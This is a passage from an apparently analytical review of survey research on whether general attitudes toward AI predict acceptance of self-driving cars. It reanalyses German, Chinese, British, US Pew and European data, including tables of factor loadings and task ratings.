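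German men were more willing than German women to use the car (6.9 against 4.8) and more accepting of AI (5.8 against 4.5). Pooling two groups that differ in the same direction on both measures raises the correlation, even if the link within each group stays the same. Judging from the means and standard deviations, this accounts for roughly 0.09 of the German correlation of 0.47, so whatever makes young German men keener on both explains a small part of it.

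The questionnaire's design could also have produced a link between attitudes toward AI and willingness to use the car. Respondents read a short introduction about AI in daily life and rated the five products before they reached the ATAI statements, so they may have been thinking of the car when they judged AI. Sindermann and colleagues therefore ran a control survey of 82 people at a technological university in Chengdu, with no introduction and no hint that the products involved AI. Willingness to use the car correlated at 0.52 with Acceptance and at −0.04 with Fear. Neither correlation differs significantly from the main Chinese result.

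Because the control survey had so few participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.66 for Acceptance and from −0.26 to 0.18 for Fear. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the Acceptance link does not depend on telling people that self-driving cars use AI, but almost no evidence about Fear. It also can't show why the Acceptance link remains when people aren't told. Students at a technological university presumably know that these cars use AI, but a general liking for new technology would link acceptance of AI to willingness to use a self-driving car even in someone who didn't know.

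### Why acceptance predicts better than fear

Measurement noise does not explain the gap between the German correlations. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that usually runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale. In Germany it was 0.65 for Acceptance and 0.66 for Fear, both rather low, as expected for scales of two or three questions. Correcting for this noise would strengthen the correlations to about 0.58 and −0.31, but the gap would remain.

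The content of the statements is a more likely explanation. The statement about trust describes something close to what a passenger needs, while those about the end of humankind and mass unemployment have little to do with a car trip. The statement about job losses also fits poorly in the Fear subscale. Its factor loading was 0.42 in Germany and 0.23 in China, so fear of AI accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in answers in Germany and 5 per cent in China. Sindermann and colleagues suggest that students don't see job losses as a serious reason to fear AI, but that employed people might.

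Part of the gap may also come from some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. These people score high on Acceptance, Fear and willingness to use the car, which raises the correlation between Acceptance and willingness and moves the one between Fear and willingness toward zero. If this tendency added only 0.11 to each German correlation, it would turn equally strong correlations of 0.36 and −0.36 into the observed 0.47 and −0.25. The ATTARI-12 limits this problem by mixing favourable and unfavourable statements, but neither ATAI subscale does.

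Whatever the reasons, fear of AI is a poor predictor of who will refuse to use a self-driving car. This makes the American polls less puzzling, because people can become more concerned about AI without losing the kind of trust associated with willingness to use the cars.

Scale length also matters. The two Acceptance statements showed correlations of only 0.31 to 0.45 for Siri and Alexa, while Stein and colleagues found 0.60 for voice assistants using twelve statements. Some of the difference probably reflects noise in the shorter scale and in the single question about willingness. Some must come from asking about use rather than liking, since a person can like Alexa but not want one at home.

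Student samples could also make the correlations too low, although these students' answers about cars did vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points on the 0–10 scale in both countries. Collecting every answer in one sitting pushes the correlations up, since a good mood or a fondness for high numbers affects all of a person's answers at once. The net effect is unknown.

The students' fear of AI may not be typical either. *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI* (2026), an Australian study, found that adults over 60 were less fearful or negative about AI than younger adults. People who had used AI, or intended to, were also more accepting and less fearful. Using AI may have improved their attitudes, or they may have tried it because they already liked it.

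### Comfort, capability and the direction of the link

Schepman and Rodway (2020), in *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, took the opposite approach and used people's views of specific applications to predict their general attitude. Their scale, the GAAIS, has twelve positive statements ("Artificial Intelligence is exciting") and eight negative ones ("I find Artificial Intelligence sinister"). The two sets had too little in common to justify a single overall score, so the researchers keep separate Positive and Negative subscales. Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, confirmed that division. Two scales that different teams developed separately thus both distinguish hopes about AI from misgivings.

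In the 2020 study, researchers surveyed 99 British workers recruited online in May 2019. After completing the GAAIS, participants rated 42 tasks taken from newspaper stories about AI, first for how comfortable they would feel with AI performing the task and then for how capable they thought AI was compared with humans. For "driving a car", 44 people were uncomfortable, 20 were neutral and 35 were comfortable. Forty-eight thought AI was less capable than humans at driving, 24 equally capable and 27 more capable.

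Schepman and Rodway found that the tasks fell into two clusters. One consisted of data-heavy or easily automated work, such as spotting exam fraud. The other, which included driving, involved human judgement, such as selecting staff or acting as a family doctor. People were much less comfortable with AI doing the judgement tasks.

The Positive subscale correlated at 0.68 with average comfort with the judgement tasks, and at 0.52 with AI's perceived capability at them. When the researchers put comfort and capability for both clusters into one model, only comfort still predicted the Positive subscale. Driving was one of ten tasks in the comfort average, with a loading of 0.52, so the 0.68 correlation does not apply to driving alone. If driving is related to general attitude only through what the ten tasks share, comfort with AI driving should correlate with the Positive subscale at around 0.4,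 not far below the German and Chinese results.

Among people who were equally comfortable, capability ratings did not predict general attitudes toward AI, which suggests that people don't build their view of AI by weighing how well each product works. Schepman and Rodway suggest that comfort is more emotional, and so closer to a general attitude, while people can admire AI's potential and still make a separate, less emotional assessment of its current limits. If so, the spillover between attitudes toward AI and cars is mostly emotional.

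But feelings about self-driving cars and feelings about AI can each influence the other. A pedestrian who finds an empty driver's seat creepy may come to find AI creepy. Capability could also matter by making people more comfortable. When the researchers left comfort out of the model, capability predicted the Positive subscale, though not the Negative one. The researchers chose to predict general attitude from comfort rather than the reverse, but the correlation is the same either way, so it doesn't show which influences the other.

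The result suggests that the size of the link depends on which outcome a researcher measures. General attitude to AI should be more closely related to comfort in a driverless car than to judgements of whether AI drives better than people.

The same study reports a correlation that the ATTARI-12 research lacked. Schepman and Rodway measured technological optimism with an established questionnaire (a typical item is "Technology gives people more control over their daily lives") and found that it correlated at 0.58 with the Positive subscale. That correlation is high enough to make optimism a plausible shared cause of positive attitudes toward AI and willingness to use a self-driving car. But to produce the German correlation of 0.47 on its own, optimism would have to correlate with willingness at about 0.8, which is probably too high for willingness measured with a single question. The estimate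 is rough because it combines figures from different scales and countries, but it suggests that optimism explains only part of the link.

Personality looks less promising as a shared cause. Schepman and Rodway found introverts more favourable to AI, but they cite earlier research by Qu and colleagues that found extraverts more accepting of self-driving cars. Extraversion would therefore affect the two attitudes in opposite directions. Distrust of corporations is a more plausible shared cause. People who distrusted corporations more had less favourable scores on both GAAIS subscales, and they would have reason to be wary of robotaxi operators too, though Schepman and Rodway didn't ask about such operators.

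In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2026) used earlier samples to cut the GAAIS to ten statements, then tested the short version on a new representative sample of 500 people in the UK. They reversed the direction of the earlier analysis and successfully predicted comfort with seven types of AI application from the two subscales. The abstract gives the result for the seven types together and doesn't name driving as one of them, so the study is better evidence that general attitudes predict comfort with AI applications overall than with self-driving cars in particular.

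### What an average of eleven uses conceals

Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, analysed face-to-face interviews with a nationwide probability sample of 10,294 adults in China, which avoids the weaknesses of student and volunteer samples. The interviews took place between October 2024 and February 2025. Respondents rated eleven uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

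The Chinese public ranked driverless vehicles seventh, with an average of 4.55, just behind generative AI such as ChatGPT (4.58). Smart vehicles that keep a human involved came second (4.98), five ranks above driverless ones. Household robots such as robot vacuums came first (5.66) and virtual companions last (3.96).

Fifty-five per cent of the sample had never heard of driverless vehicles, yet 95 per cent rated them, so more than half of the ratings must have come from people new to the idea. The awareness figures may be too low, since only 12 per cent reported having heard of generative AI, which is hard to believe for that date. Low awareness creates ideal conditions for substitution, but it doesn't prove that substitution occurred, because anyone who has sat in a car can form some view of one without a driver.

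Ding and colleagues came close to testing substitution when they separately analysed the best-known use, household robots, and the least-known, virtual companions. Substitution predicts that general beliefs about AI will matter more for the less familiar product. The coefficient for AI's perceived benefits was larger for virtual companions (0.39) than for household robots (0.33). But people's answers about virtual companions also varied more, which is enough to explain the difference if the coefficients are in raw scale points, as they appear to be.

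The survey also measured the perceived benefits and risks of AI separately, with a more surprising result than the ATAI study's. Perceived benefits correlated with overall acceptance at 0.49. Perceived risks, such as job losses, privacy violations and biased algorithms, also correlated positively, at 0.11, so people who saw more risk were slightly more accepting. Ding and colleagues call this "vigilant trust" and suggest that people who engage closely with AI notice both its advantages and its dangers. A habit of agreeing with statements would also produce a small positive correlation, so the safer conclusion is that general worry about AI did little to reduce acceptance.

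That acceptance score was each person's average across all eleven uses. Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.85, which Ding and colleagues treat as grounds for using the score to measure general orientation toward AI. To calculate the score, they dropped everyone who answered "do not know" on a key question. This left 6,617 people and probably removed many of those who knew least.

An index like this differs from the ATTARI-12, which measures attitudes independently of specific contexts (Gnambs, 2025). Two of the eleven uses in the index are vehicles, so using it to predict acceptance of driverless cars would be partly circular.

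The high alpha is also less reassuring than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of questions. An alpha of 0.85 across eleven questions implies that the ratings of any two uses correlate at only about 0.34 on average. A typical rating would then correlate at about 0.53 with the average of the other ten, close to the correlation between willingness to use a self-driving car and Acceptance in the ATAI study. Among Chinese adults, the average rating of ten uses of AI would therefore leave about 72 per cent of the variation in ratings of the eleventh unexplained.

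## Excitement, trust, bias and impersonation: the 2024 Pew data on AI as a driver

In August 2024, Pew asked the same group of U.S. adults general questions about AI and one about AI as a driver. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 5,410 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel took part, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The survey therefore comes closer to showing whether the link between views of AI and views of self-driving cars holds across the whole country, which studies of students and volunteers can't show.

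Pew published the answers to each question separately. In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, Rafe and Das (2026) studied whether people who see dangerous driving around them prefer AI drivers. As part of that study, they combined seven of Pew's questions into a measure of general AI orientation.

### Seven questions in one index

The table lists the seven questions with their factor loadings. The last two columns compare the public's answers with those of 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew surveyed separately. These experts had published or presented at AI conferences.

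| Question | Loading | Loading squared | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI benefit or harm you personally? | 0.81 | 0.66 | 24% benefit | 76% benefit |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years | 0.80 | 0.63 | 17% positive | 56% positive |
| More excited or more concerned about AI | 0.79 | 0.63 | 11% more excited | 47% more excited |
| Comfort with your control over AI in your life | 0.59 | 0.35 | 19% comfortable | 38% comfortable |
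| Will you ever trust AI with important decisions for you? | 0.55 | 0.30 | 13% yes | 51% yes |
| Worry about bias in AI decisions | 0.52 | 0.27 | 55% very or extremely | 55% very or extremely |
| Worry about AI impersonating people | 0.50 | 0.25 | 78% very or extremely | 65% very or extremely |

The first three questions measure overall opinion of AI, and each has a loading of about 0.8. The public was mostly pessimistic. In the full results from Pew Research Center (2025), 43 per cent expected AI to harm them, and a third weren't sure.

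The question about control is harder to interpret. Asked whether they were comfortable with the control they had over AI in their lives or would like more, 55 per cent of people wanted more. But so did 57 per cent of the experts, most of whom expected AI to benefit them. People can evidently like AI and still want more control over it, which may be why the loading is only 0.59.

The question about trusting AI with important decisions seems the closest of the seven to what a passenger in a driverless car does. Its loading on the general attitude is 0.55, so that attitude explains only 30 per cent of the variation in answers. People may refuse to let AI choose their medical treatment or invest their savings for reasons that have little to do with whether they like AI.

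The average of the seven squared loadings, called the average variance extracted, is 0.44. Researchers usually want it to be at least 0.50. Rafe and Das accept 0.44 under a looser rule, which allows values as low as 0.40 when the index as a whole is reliable enough. The index meets that condition, with a reliability of 0.84, but more than half of the variation in answers to a typical question still comes from something other than the attitude that all seven share.

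The squared loadings average 0.64 for the three overall verdicts but only 0.29 for the other four questions. The scoring method gives more weight to questions with higher loadings. Its formula, applied to the published figures, gives the three verdicts about 69 per cent of the total weight, and bias and impersonation together about 14 per cent. The index therefore mainly measures whether people expect AI to turn out well for themselves and the country.

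Some evidence suggests that the two worries belong to a separate attitude. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), men were more likely than women to expect personal benefit from AI (31 against 18 per cent) and to be more excited than concerned (15 against 7 per cent). On most specific worries, however, men and women in the general public differed very little.

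A second sign comes from *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, in which Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 US adults, from a panel matched to the census, how worried they were about eight possible results of AI, including faked election material and scam calls. The answers formed a scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, which implies that any two of them correlated at about 0.46 on average. If a single attitude explained everything in Rafe and Das's index, worries about bias and impersonation would correlate at only about 0.26, the product of their loadings. Pew's two worries probably correlate more strongly than that, because they resemble those in the other survey and appeared together in one list with the same answer options.

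Palm and colleagues also found that worrying about AI differs from opposing it. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that scientists should understand all of AI's problems before releasing more of it. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.22 points more worry but only 0.07 points less support for developing AI. This fits Schepman and Rodway's finding that hopes and misgivings about AI need separate scores.

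### Impersonation, bias and pedestrians

In a typical case of AI impersonation, software imitates a grandson's voice on the phone and asks for money. Self-driving software doesn't impersonate anyone, and it is dangerous when it works badly, whereas a faked voice is dangerous when the AI works well. Someone may be very worried about impersonation because they think AI is highly capable, which would be a reason to rate its driving higher.

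The worry could still be linked to a low opinion of AI's driving for other reasons. Someone who blames technology companies for the scam calls may also distrust the companies behind driverless cars. In the same survey, 59 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Anxious people may also worry about every item a survey asks about.

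Because 78 per cent were very or extremely worried, the question also does little to distinguish one respondent from another. The experts were nearly as worried about impersonation as the public and exactly as worried about bias, yet they rated AI's driving far higher. This shows that a group can worry a great deal about both without thinking that AI drives badly. A comparison of two groups can't establish how worry and driving ratings are related among individuals, however, and the expert sample represents only those who replied.

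Worry about bias applies more clearly to driving, because a car's software could detect some pedestrians less reliably than others. Few respondents were probably thinking of this, though. The Pew Research Center (2025) questionnaire had asked them to judge AI at making hiring, lending and parole decisions before it asked about bias, so those were the obvious examples.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier tests that found such differences in software that detects pedestrians in camera images. The software missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and its miss rate (the share of pedestrians it failed to detect) was 1.19 per cent higher for women than for men. In low light, it was 2.8 per cent less precise for people with darker skin. A later study of the same characteristics found larger gaps at night, but it used fewer than 5,000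 hand-labelled pedestrians per dataset.

Their own, much larger test examined posture, using about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The eight detectors they tried tended to miss people whose legs were close together, whose arms were straight or who stood side-on to the camera. The last matters most for safety, because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on.

Miss rates differed more between detectors than between demographic groups. At the same confidence setting, Cascade R-CNN missed 8 per cent of pedestrians and MGAN missed 44 per cent. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector in the test, also had the smallest differences between postures.

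Evidence on skin colour remains thin. *InsightBoard* (2026) describes a tool of the same name that helps developers spot uneven performance. Its pilot data, drawn from a large collection of driving images, include 2,883 pedestrians labelled as light-skinned, 847 labelled as dark-skinned and 6,614 whose skin tone is unknown.

These tests used single photographs rather than working robotaxis. A moving car's cameras capture the same person many times, and Waymo's cars also use radar and laser sensors, which depend much less on daylight. The tests are good evidence that detection can be uneven, but only weak evidence of how often this endangers anyone.

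Human drivers can also be biased. In a field experiment in Portland, Oregon, published in 2015, Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins found that about twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians waiting at a crossing as passed white pedestrians. A well-informed person who cares about bias could therefore prefer either a human or an AI driver.

### How Americans rate AI as a driver

For each of eight tasks, Pew asked people to compare today's AI with humans who do the work for a living. One task was to "drive someone from one place to another".

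| Task | AI better | About the same | AI worse | Not sure | Experts: AI better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a medical diagnosis | 26% | 15% | 33% | 26% | 41% |
| Drive someone from one place to another | 19% | 20% | 37% | 23% | 51% |
| Decide who gets a loan | 19% | 20% | 39% | 23% | 41% |
| Write a news story | 19% | 20% | 41% | 20% | 33% |
| Write a song | 14% | 19% | 43% | 23% | 16% |
| Provide customer service | 19% | 19% | 47% | 16% | 42% |
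| Decide who gets parole | 10% | 11% | 49% | 29% | 20% |
| Make a hiring decision | 11% | 15% | 51% | 22% | 19% |

The public rated AI's driving fairly high compared with other tasks. Only medical diagnosis had a smaller share of people who thought AI would do worse. The answers for driving were almost the same as those for loan decisions, even though driving errors can injure people.

Most people who thought AI would drive well were not enthusiastic about AI in general. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents thought AI would drive at least as well as a professional, but only 11 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI. So at least seven in ten of those who rated AI's driving this highly must have been more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited, apart from the few who skipped the question.

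The experts' answers differed from the public's most on driving, with a gap of 32 points. The experts also distinguished more between tasks. The share who thought AI would do better ranged from 16 per cent for songs to 51 per cent for driving, while the public's answers ranged only from 10 to 26 per cent. The contrast remains when those who were unsure are left out. Substitution would produce this pattern, since people who know little about each task would rely more on one general impression of AI. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experts differ from the public in many ways besides knowledge.

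Another answer suggests that many Americans don't think of driving when they think of AI. Pew asked how AI would affect particular jobs over the next 20 years, with half the sample asked about truck drivers and the other half about cashiers. Only 33 per cent expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62 per cent of experts, while 73 per cent expected fewer for cashiers. In 2021, 83 per cent had expected many drivers to lose their jobs, but that question asked people to suppose that driverless cars were widespread, so the two figures for drivers aren't directly comparable. Still, if driving were a large part of what people meant by "AI", more than a third would probably have seen a threat to truck drivers. Views of self-driving cars are therefore less likely to have spilled over into views of AI by 2024.

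The driving question asks respondents to evaluate AI as a driver, and a favourable evaluation falls well short of acceptance. Respondents compare AI with a professional, such as a taxi driver, and "better" might refer to safety, smoothness or how much the driver talks. The question doesn't mention a self-driving car or ask whether respondents would get into one. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which uses other questions from the same survey, cautions that those questions measure general attitudes to AI, not acceptance of AI in transport.

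YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* asked for a similar comparison, but with AI a decade from now. Twenty-two per cent thought it would drive cars better than professionals, 18 per cent about as well and 43 per cent worse. These answers are no more hopeful than those Pew received about AI today, though the samples and answer options differed.

### How strong the link is

Rafe and Das scored the driving answers as 1 for "worse", 2 for "not sure", 3 for "about the same" and 4 for "better". They predicted that score from AI orientation, concern about local driving and a set of control variables. The standardised coefficient for AI orientation was 0.293, by far the largest in the model. A person one standard deviation more favourable to AI scored about a third of a point higher on driving than an otherwise similar person.

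A third of a point is a small difference. Someone one standard deviation above the average in AI orientation has an expected score two-thirds of a point higher than someone one standard deviation below it, which is less than the step from "worse" to "not sure". All the predictors together explained 12.4 per cent of the variance. Judging from the published coefficient and its standard error, about 8 of those 12.4 percentage points depend on AI orientation alone.

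Treating the four answers as equally spaced numbers is a simplification, so Rafe and Das also ran an ordered model, which uses only their order. Its coefficient of 0.610 means that one more unit of AI orientation (about one standard deviation) multiplies the odds of a more favourable answer by about 1.8. If someone has a 19 per cent chance of answering "better", a person one unit more favourable to AI has a chance of about 30 per cent. The model assumes that the multiplier is the same at every step of the scale, but six of the nine predictors failed a test of that assumption, so the 1.8 is best read as an average.

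The link is weaker than among the German students, where acceptance of AI and willingness to use a self-driving car had a correlation of 0.47. Part of the difference may be due to the question, which asks for a judgement of what AI can do. Schepman and Rodway's results suggested that a general attitude is tied more closely to comfort than to such judgements. The American model also holds other variables fixed, and its outcome is a single question with four answers, both of which tend to lower the figure.

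The coefficient hardly varied by where people lived. The unstandardised coefficient was 0.337 among urban respondents and 0.339 among both suburban and rural ones. Such close agreement is partly luck, because with only about 1,300 urban and 1,200 rural respondents, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference of 0.09 between those two groups.

It also provides little evidence about substitution. City dwellers were more likely to have seen a robotaxi, which should weaken the link, but in August 2024 the cars carried passengers in only a handful of American cities. The same analysis might give different results now. People have also become more familiar with AI. According to Gizmodo, half of Americans used chatbots by the time of Pew's 2026 survey, up from 33 per cent in the summer of 2024, though only 16 per cent expected AI to be good for society.

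Question order may have strengthened the link a little. Respondents judged AI's driving and the seven other tasks before answering four of the seven index questions, including the one on personal benefit. Someone who had just said that AI was worse than people at every task may have been more inclined to expect harm from it.

### Unsure answers and overlapping controls

Nearly a quarter of respondents were not sure how AI would compare with a professional driver. Rafe and Das rank this answer between "worse" and "about the same" because they consider uncertainty less favourable to AI than saying it equals a human. But this ranking treats people with no opinion as if they held a mildly negative one. Pew's Eileen Yam told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, which is why Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer.

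The ranking is questionable, but it probably didn't create the link. Four of the index questions also had a "not sure" option, and Pew's percentages reproduce Rafe and Das's averages only if "not sure" counts as the midpoint. Because the public was pessimistic, the midpoint is above average on all four. Someone unsure about everything would therefore score slightly above average on those questions and slightly below average on driving, which makes the link look weaker than it is. Dropping such people from the analysis would be a simple check.

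Two of the control variables, confidence in companies to use AI responsibly and the belief that AI will cause major harm, are themselves attitudes to AI. Holding them fixed removes part of the effect of general attitudes that the model is supposed to measure, so the full link could be stronger than 0.293.

These controls may not have done much, however. Together with concern about local driving and driving frequency, they explain only 7.3 per cent of the variance in AI orientation. Confidence in AI companies and fear of major harm should explain more than that by themselves. Rafe and Das may have left "not sure", which Pew codes as 6 after five ordered answers, in the data as a sixth step. They also report a single coefficient for race and ethnicity and another for region, which suggests that they treated the category codes as quantities. That would make the adjustment for both unreliable.

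A more serious gap is that the model omits technological optimism. Palm and colleagues found that people who believed science can overcome almost any problem were more favourable to AI on all four measures. If the same people also think well of automated driving, some of the 0.293 reflects a shared cause.

### Men, women and age

Women were less favourable to AI than men and also rated its driving lower. Among women and men with the same AI orientation, women still rated its driving about 0.25 points lower on the four-point scale. Women's less favourable orientation accounts for a further 0.08 points, so general attitudes to AI explain only about a quarter of the total gap.

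It is unknown whether the link is equally strong in men and women, because Rafe and Das contradict themselves. In their results, they report that AI orientation did not significantly predict the driving evaluation in either sex separately, which they attribute to the smaller samples. But in their discussion, they call the link stable across gender groups.

Small samples can't explain why no link was reported in either sex. The coefficient is about 21 times its standard error in the full sample, and should still be about 15 times in half the sample. The link was also highly significant in the rural group, which was smaller than either sex would be. The report of no link in either sex is therefore probably a mistake, but that doesn't confirm the claim that the link is stable. The question is worth settling because the correlation among the German students was much higher for women than for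 men.

Older people were slightly less favourable to AI, but with other variables held fixed, they rated its driving no lower than younger people did. Yet in YouGov's 2026 poll, young people were about three times as likely as the over-65s to be enthusiastic about driverless cars. Older Americans' reluctance may therefore have little to do with how well they think AI drives. The comparison is rough because the variables held fixed include how much people use AI and the internet, which differs greatly by age.

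### What the seven questions would show separately

Rafe and Das did not test the seven questions separately, so their result can't show whether worry about bias or impersonation predicts how people judge self-driving vehicles. Pew makes the survey data available to other researchers, who could run that test.

If each question in the index is related to the driving evaluation only through the attitude that all seven share, its correlation with that evaluation should be roughly its loading times 0.29. The predicted correlations are about 0.24 for personal benefit, 0.23 for excitement or concern, 0.16 for trusting AI with decisions, and 0.15 for each of the two worries. After allowing for weighting, the survey is large enough to measure such correlations to within about 0.03, so departures from these predictions would be detectable.

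Impersonation is the most likely to depart from the expected pattern. Its correlation may be well below 0.15, and may vanish once the three overall verdicts are held fixed. Trust in AI's decisions could have a higher correlation than expected, since a passenger also hands over decisions. If trust predicted ratings of AI's driving better than excitement does, pollsters who want to know how people will receive driverless cars would be asking the wrong general question. Even with a correlation of 0.23, the excitement question that Pew repeats so often would account for only about 5 per cent of the differences in those ratings.

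The other tasks could serve as a comparison. If people associate bias with decisions about hiring, loans and parole, worry about it should matter more for those tasks than for driving. If it mattered just as much for driving, it would more likely reflect general unease about AI.

They could also show whether the link is specific to driving. Rafe and Das report that AI orientation predicted the ratings of all the tasks they examined, so people who like AI may think it is better at everything. A researcher could subtract each person's average rating of the other seven tasks from their driving rating and test whether AI orientation predicts the difference.

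## AI or technology in general: European drivers and a German study of trust

Rafe and Das could not test whether technological optimism explains people's views of both AI and self-driving cars. European researchers have studied feelings about technology in some detail, but have mostly not asked about AI.

### Technological optimism among 11,827 drivers

*Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) reports a survey of 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries in the summer of 2016. The drivers came from a market-research company's online panel, so they were not a probability sample. The tyre maker Goodyear funded the survey but had no role in the paper.

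Forty-four per cent of the drivers were uncomfortable with the idea of using an AV, and 26 per cent were comfortable. Slightly fewer (41 per cent) were uncomfortable with the idea of driving alongside AVs, and 29 per cent were comfortable. After each question, respondents rated statements that might explain their answer. The researchers averaged the ratings of selected statements into an index of views on AVs, from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (enthusiastic). The average score was 2.6.

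Combining comfort with using AVs and comfort with driving alongside them could hide mixed views like those of Ana, the translator who plans to ride in a driverless car but hates cycling near one. But the two had a correlation of 0.82 among the drivers, so few of them were like her.

The researchers measured technological optimism by averaging answers to questions about new technology in general, some adapted from a 2010 European survey on biotechnology. They also measured enjoyment of driving and "driving sociability". Sociable drivers here are those who agree with statements about being considerate to other road users and disagree with combative ones.

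The table gives standardised coefficients for five of the eleven countries. They are approximate because the conversion from the published coefficients uses the spread of answers in all eleven countries combined.

| Predictor of a favourable view of AVs | Belgium | Germany | Netherlands | Italy | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological optimism | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Having or wanting advanced technology in one's own car | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
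| Enjoyment of driving | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Driving sociability | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Variance explained by the whole model | 31% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 14% |

Drivers who were optimistic about technology viewed AVs more favourably in all eleven countries, and those who enjoy driving viewed them less favourably. Sociable drivers also viewed them less favourably, except in Italy, Serbia and the Czech Republic, where the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. In Germany, a driver one standard deviation more optimistic about technology scored about 0.2 points higher on the five-point index than an otherwise similar driver.

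Optimism therefore meets one requirement for a shared cause, since it goes with favourable views of AVs. But the link is modest, with a correlation of 0.26 between optimism and the index across all the countries. In Schepman and Rodway's British study, technological optimism and positive attitudes to AI correlated at 0.58. If optimism were the only thing connecting views of AI with views of AVs, the two should correlate at about 0.58 × 0.26, or 0.15. Correcting the drivers' figure for measurement error raises the expected correlation only to 0.19. Sindermann and colleagues found a much higher correlation between the two, 0.47, among German students.

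The comparison is rough, because it combines drivers, students and British workers, and people who favour biotechnology may not like computers. Question order could also have affected the drivers' answers, since they judged technology in general shortly before they judged AVs. Tennant and colleagues found that asking about sociability first didn't change people's views of AVs, but they didn't test the technology questions this way.

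Many of the drivers' opinions were also unsettled. Near the end, the survey repeated its question about using an AV, and 39 per cent of those with an opinion gave a different answer. Twice as many had become more comfortable as had become less comfortable. Optimism can't predict answers very accurately if people change them within a single questionnaire.

### Why sociability matters less to optimists

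Sociable drivers tended to be slightly more optimistic about technology than others, yet less favourable to AVs. This led Tennant and colleagues to test for an interaction, in which the effect of one predictor depends on the level of another. They found one in eight of the eleven countries. It was strongest in the Netherlands, where the relevant part of the model is

predicted index = … − 0.99 × optimism − 1.24 × sociability + 0.33 × optimism × sociability.

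The two negative coefficients can't be read alone, because nobody scores zero on either scale. The change in the index for each extra point of sociability is −1.24 + 0.33 × optimism, which is sociability's own coefficient plus the interaction. For a Dutch driver with a rather low optimism score of 2.5, each extra point of sociability goes with a drop of about 0.42 in the index. At a rather high score of 3.7, the drop is only about 0.02. Among drivers who are optimistic about technology, then, sociable ones are hardly warier of AVs than unsociable ones.

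The same formula implies that optimism matters more among sociable drivers. One more point of optimism goes with a rise in the index of about 0.16 at a sociability score of 3.5 and about 0.49 at 4.5. Tennant and colleagues write that sociability weakens the link between optimism and views of AVs, which contradicts their own coefficients.

Perhaps considerate drivers, who rely on a wave or a nod to settle who goes first, wonder whether software can take part in such exchanges and judge by their general faith in technology. That would be a form of substitution, based on people's attitude toward technology in general rather than AI. The interaction is small. Adding it raised the variance explained from 22.8 to 24.6 per cent in the Netherlands and by less than one percentage point in Germany.

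Sociable drivers disliked the idea of AVs, but this did not make them hostile to AVs on the road. When the survey asked drivers to imagine an AV stuck behind a parked truck, the least sociable were the most likely to say they wouldn't help it.

### From personality to trust in the car

The psychologists Kraus, Scholz and Baumann studied the personality traits behind trust in automated driving. They arranged people's characteristics in layers, from basic personality to attitudes about automation, on the theory that broad traits affect trust mainly by shaping narrower ones. They developed this model with one sample and replicated it with another.

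One of the narrower traits is affinity for technology, the enjoyment of trying out and using new devices. Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (*Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024) measured it with statements such as "I am quick to incorporate new technologies into my life." It differs a little from optimism, since someone can believe technology improves life and still dislike setting up a new phone.

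Another general attitude is the propensity to trust automation. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) defines a propensity to trust as a fairly stable expectation that a whole group, such as people or machines, can be relied on. For automation, the group includes robots, automated vehicles and other systems that use AI. Walker and colleagues call this dispositional trust and point out that people have it before they use a particular system.

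*Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, a review, describes two paths in the model. More neurotic people have less affinity for technology, and people with less affinity for technology trust automated driving less. Extraverted and agreeable people trust other people more, and those who trust other people also trust automated driving more. The propensity to trust automation and prior acceptance of automated driving are the last factors in the model before trust itself.

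Because each route has several steps, basic personality should have only a small effect on trust. In an invented example, neuroticism might have a standardised coefficient of −0.3 on affinity for technology, affinity 0.4 on propensity to trust automation, and propensity 0.5 on trust in the car. The effect of neuroticism on trust by this route would be the product of the three, −0.06. A very anxious person would then be only slightly less trusting than a calm one, even though each step has a sizeable effect.

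Kraus, Scholz and Baumann's model fitted the data well in both samples and explained a large share of the differences in trust. However, one of the predictors, acceptance of automated driving, is close to trust itself, which makes that result less impressive. The order of the layers is based on theory, and the influence could also run the other way, since a good experience with lane-keeping assistance might lead someone to like technology more.

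Under this model, either liking technology or tending to trust people could make someone favour both chatbots and robotaxis. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* reports Kraus and colleagues' finding that trust in people predicted the propensity to trust automation, but was less closely related to trust in the automated system itself than that propensity was. A study that adjusted only for technological optimism would miss the part of the link between attitudes to AI and to self-driving cars that comes from trusting people.

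### How much technology attitudes add in Hungary

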